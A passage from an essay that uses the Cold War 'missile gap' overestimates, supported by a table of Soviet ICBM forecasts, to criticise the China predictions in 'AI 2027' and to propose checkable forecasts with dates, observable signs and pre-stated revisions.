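| Air Force intelligence, late 1957 | 1960 | 500 | 2 at the end of the year |
| CIA, early 1960 | End of 1960 | 36 | 2 |
| CIA, early 1960 | Mid-1961 | 100 | About 4 |
| US intelligence agencies jointly | Mid-1961 | 140–200 on launchers | About 4 |
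| Air Force intelligence chief, November 1959 | Mid-1961 | 250, with 185 on launchers | About 4 |

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives the CIA's forecasts, the 1957 Air Force figure and the count for 1960. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* contains the joint forecast, in which Air Force intelligence leaned towards the top of the range. Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the figure of four, and the site Weapons and Warfare gives the forecast from November 1959.

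Day calls the gap "a moving target", and the Air Force did push back its own forecast. In late 1957 it expected 500 Soviet missiles in 1960. In November 1959, with almost none deployed, its intelligence chief expected 500 in mid-1962 and 800 a year after that, so the huge Soviet force was still about two and a half years away. Either forecast alone might have been an honest error, but together they seem to reflect a belief about the Soviet Union that missed dates could not change.

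Part of the problem was that analysts often treated estimates of what the Soviet Union could build as forecasts of what it would build. An official estimate of August 1958 said it had the technical and industrial capability to have 100 ICBMs in 1960. It deployed very few of its first model, which was cumbersome and slow to prepare for launch. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made more accurate estimates because they started from different assumptions. *AI 2027* is open to the same mistake because it has much better evidence about China's chips than about its leaders' intentions.

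Analysts corrected the estimates quickly once American satellites had photographed more of the Soviet Union and a Soviet officer, Oleg Penkovsky, had passed documents to the West. In September 1961, the joint estimate of deployed Soviet ICBMs fell from 140–200 to 10–25, which, as Weapons and Warfare notes, was still too high. The United States had never been behind. In a 1968 talking paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, the CIA admitted that the estimates had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects. It argued that they had contributed to the scare but had not caused it, since the Soviet launches of 1957 had impressed estimators, politicians and the public.

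The United States kept building missiles after the September estimate dispelled the belief in a missile gap that had helped to justify the build-up. President Kennedy had asked Congress in March 1961 for money to speed up several missile programmes. Gresham describes how Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, tried to decide how many of the new Minuteman missiles the country needed, while the head of Strategic Air Command pressed for 10,000. The United States eventually built about 1,000, which was still hundreds of times the Soviet force of 1961. In a 1967 speech, McNamara said that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, and that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one.

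So a false forecast about a rival can lead a country to build missiles that remain after the forecast fails, and the rival may then respond to them. The parallel with AI is incomplete, because American companies would be building datacentres for their customers anyway, and the Soviet Union did want a large missile force and later built one. But if Washington merged its AI companies because it expected a Chinese national project, it probably would not separate them again after learning that there was no such project.

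It was also easier to count missiles than it would be to detect China waking up to the AI race. Satellites can photograph launch sites and might photograph an unusually large datacentre, but their images cannot reveal a decision to share model weights.

### Making the prediction checkable

A useful prediction about China's response needs a date, a sign that outsiders could observe, and a statement of what its failure would change. *AI 2027* gave a clear date and some observable signs, such as the share of new chips going to a single site, though the early sharing of ideas between companies would be hard to see. It did not state what to conclude if mid-2026 passed without the predicted response. In their February grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed the indicators they would follow closely during 2026: studies of how much AI speeds up research, company revenues and valuations, the length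 of coding tasks AI can complete, and other benchmarks. None of these concerned China or any government.

A better version might predict that by the end of 2027, a single project will use at least 40% of China's AI compute. Outsiders could look for Chinese companies running short of chips while domestic production rises, and for leading researchers from several companies moving to one organisation. The forecaster would name a neutral person in advance to judge the evidence, and would specify how loosely to interpret the prediction. A state investment fund buying shares in DeepSeek would not count, nor would a network that rents out spare capacity.

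The forecaster would also write down what they would change if the forecast were wrong. With the numbers used earlier, a second miss would cut the probability that the political model is right from about a third to just over a fifth. The forecaster might commit to dropping the claim that Beijing's response is predictable if that happened, while keeping the same takeoff date.

Edison's missing condition for the American government project could take a similar form. Aschenbrenner expected the project by 2027 or 2028, so the grade could become "Wrong" on 1 January 2029 if no law or presidential order had by then put a leading company's AGI research under federal direction. Defence contracts and voluntary testing agreements would not count.
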